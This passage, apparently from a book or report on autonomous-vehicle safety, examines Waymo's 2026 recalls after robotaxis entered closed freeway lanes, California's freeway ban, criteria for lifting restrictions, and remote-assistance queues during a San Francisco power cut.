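Waymo's trouble with freeways (American motorways) returned after the company lifted a restriction. It began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. The first part of the table below comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) gives the autumn incidents and vehicle count from the later recall documents.

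| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo or the state did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned roadworks in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and later recalled 3,871 systems |
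| 16 to 29 June | No new incident listed | Waymo installed new software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight further incidents in closed lanes | Waymo made an update on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | California barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways on 11 November; Waymo filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, on 19 November |

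Perception errors were only some of the causes in spring. Waymo said its cars sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The filing does not identify those hazards, so it is unclear whether any were phantom objects. The June software was meant to improve recognition and priorities, and to slow the car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had already entered one.

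By November these measures had not solved the problem. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the recall notice's description of the last three cars entering lanes "marked with cones as being closed for construction". They did so only three days after the latest update. Restricting all freeway driving was the most reliable measure available because it did not depend on recognising the cones.

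The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV cited three cars that entered roadworks near Burlingame despite earlier corrective measures, and another that tried to pass police cars on Interstate 280 while they were driving across the lanes to slow all traffic. A car can detect all the police cars in such a manoeuvre and still treat them as slow traffic to overtake.

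In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter dates the three-car entry near Burlingame to 5 November, but the recall documents list three entries on 9 November. These may be separate incidents, or one of the dates may be wrong.

Waymo pointed out that the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but this is weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. If the 11 autumn incidents were independent and each had the same chance of a collision, the method from the section on testing would give a 95% upper limit of about 24% for that chance. Some of the cars entered together, so the evidence is weaker still. People work on foot in these lanes, so even a much lower collision rate would be unacceptable.

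The state's order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides elsewhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas where Waymo had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Extending the pause beyond California was sensible because the cars run similar software and can also encounter cones at roadworks in Arizona. Waymo continued to offer rides on ordinary streets.

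A rule restricting cars to a permitted area would not have prevented these entries. The California DMV (2025) has proposed requiring manufacturers to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves in areas outside their disclosed operational design domain (ODD). A car can check its position against a map, but a lane that closes for one night is still inside the permitted area. The car needs current information about closures as well as the ability to recognise cones, and it should slow down or leave the freeway if that information conflicts with what it detects.

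### When to lift a restriction

Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, the DMV wants evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restrictions cover both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. Potter notes that Waymo can still test with trained specialists at the wheel. This lets it collect evidence without relying on the driverless system to avoid workers.

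Suppose those cars respond correctly to 300 different lane closures. If the closures are a representative sample, the failure rate is probably below 1%, but a fleet that meets 1,000 closures a week could still enter up to ten of them. The tests should include police slowing traffic, partly missing signs and other hazards close to the cones, because Waymo's cars had prioritized incorrectly in such situations.

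A problem can persist after an update meant to fix it. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a federal inquiry into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, where most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed the remedy. It would be safer to return a few cars to a few freeways first and restore the restriction automatically if incidents reach a set number.

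Waymo's second November recall, also covering 4,488 vehicles, concerned how they respond to people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed a police officer's signals until something temporarily hid the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

An officer's instruction to stop should remain in force after the officer disappears from view, until the car has evidence that it can go, such as a new signal from the officer or confirmation from remote staff. Similarly, a car that has slowed for fog should not speed up after one clear frame. Engineers could require visibility above 130 metres for 30 seconds before lifting a speed limit that applies below 100 metres, so that the car doesn't keep changing speed when visibility hovers around 100 metres.

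These rules can also make a restriction last too long. If an officer leaves without giving another signal, the car may wait at an empty junction indefinitely. After a set time, which should depend on how dangerous it is to wait there, the car should ask for help or move away slowly.

### The cost of stopping too readily

Stopping is safest when the car can first reach a place out of traffic. The Tesla in the Florida crash discussed earlier had stopped in a fast lane for reasons police could not explain (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*). A safety rule that stopped a car there would expose it to the same danger.

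A simple comparison can help engineers decide how much evidence to require. Let p be the chance that a reported hazard is real, h the chance of a serious crash if the car drives into a real one, and s the chance that stopping causes a serious crash. Stopping is the safer choice if

p > s/h

Suppose h is 5%. On a fast motorway at night, s might be 0.5%, so the car should stop only if the hazard is more than 10% likely to be real. On a quiet street, s might be 0.001%, which lowers the threshold to 0.02%. The same uncertain report could justify a stop on the street but not on the motorway, where the car should usually slow down and look for a shoulder. These values are invented. The formula treats all serious crashes as equally bad and leaves out the effect on other traffic, which can be large if many cars stop together.

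On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm their decision. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many requests for confirmation arrived close together and some answers were slow.

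Requests for remote help can quickly exceed what staff can handle, even if they keep up easily on a normal day. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 remote staff, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The staff can handle 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every two hours, so the staff receive about eight requests a minute and there is almost no queue.

Suppose that during a power cut each car sends the staff a request after every ten minutes of driving. If all 1,000 cars could keep moving, they would make 100 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 40. The queue therefore grows until only 400 cars are moving, which together make 40 requests a minute. The other 600 are stationary for about 15 minutes each, and they block the city even though every car is following a cautious rule.

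Doubling the staff or halving how often each car requests confirmation would reduce the number of stationary cars to 200. Waymo chose to reduce the need for confirmation, and said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check on perception. If glare makes a working red light look dark, a car that no longer requests confirmation could stop briefly and then drive through it. The software should therefore require evidence of a local power cut, such as several dark signals or a report from the electricity company, before it skips confirmation.

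If a power cut spreads, companies can also act before the queue forms by no longer accepting trips in the area and sending cars to park while most junctions are still passable. California's new rules let emergency officials order this too. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes electronic requests that direct a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.7 km in that time, so the order is too slow to keep a nearby car away from a fire hose, but it can stop dozens more from arriving.

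Sierra Daily News reports that cars already inside such a zone must leave. A car waiting for permission from remote staff may be unable to comply if the staff already have hundreds of requests. The queue should therefore prioritize cars that block emergency vehicles, and the cars should be able to move aside without waiting for an answer.

Barring a whole fleet from some roads can add less visible risks on others. When robotaxis can't use freeways, some passengers will travel in the same cars on ordinary streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians, and others will drive themselves. The freeway ban was still justified, because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered lanes where people were working and several fixes had failed. For a rarer or less serious problem, a regulator should compare the risk on the closed road with the risk on the roads people would use instead. A narrower restriction,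 such as barring the cars from freeways with planned roadworks at night, may prevent most of the danger and preserve more of the service if the information about roadworks is reliable.
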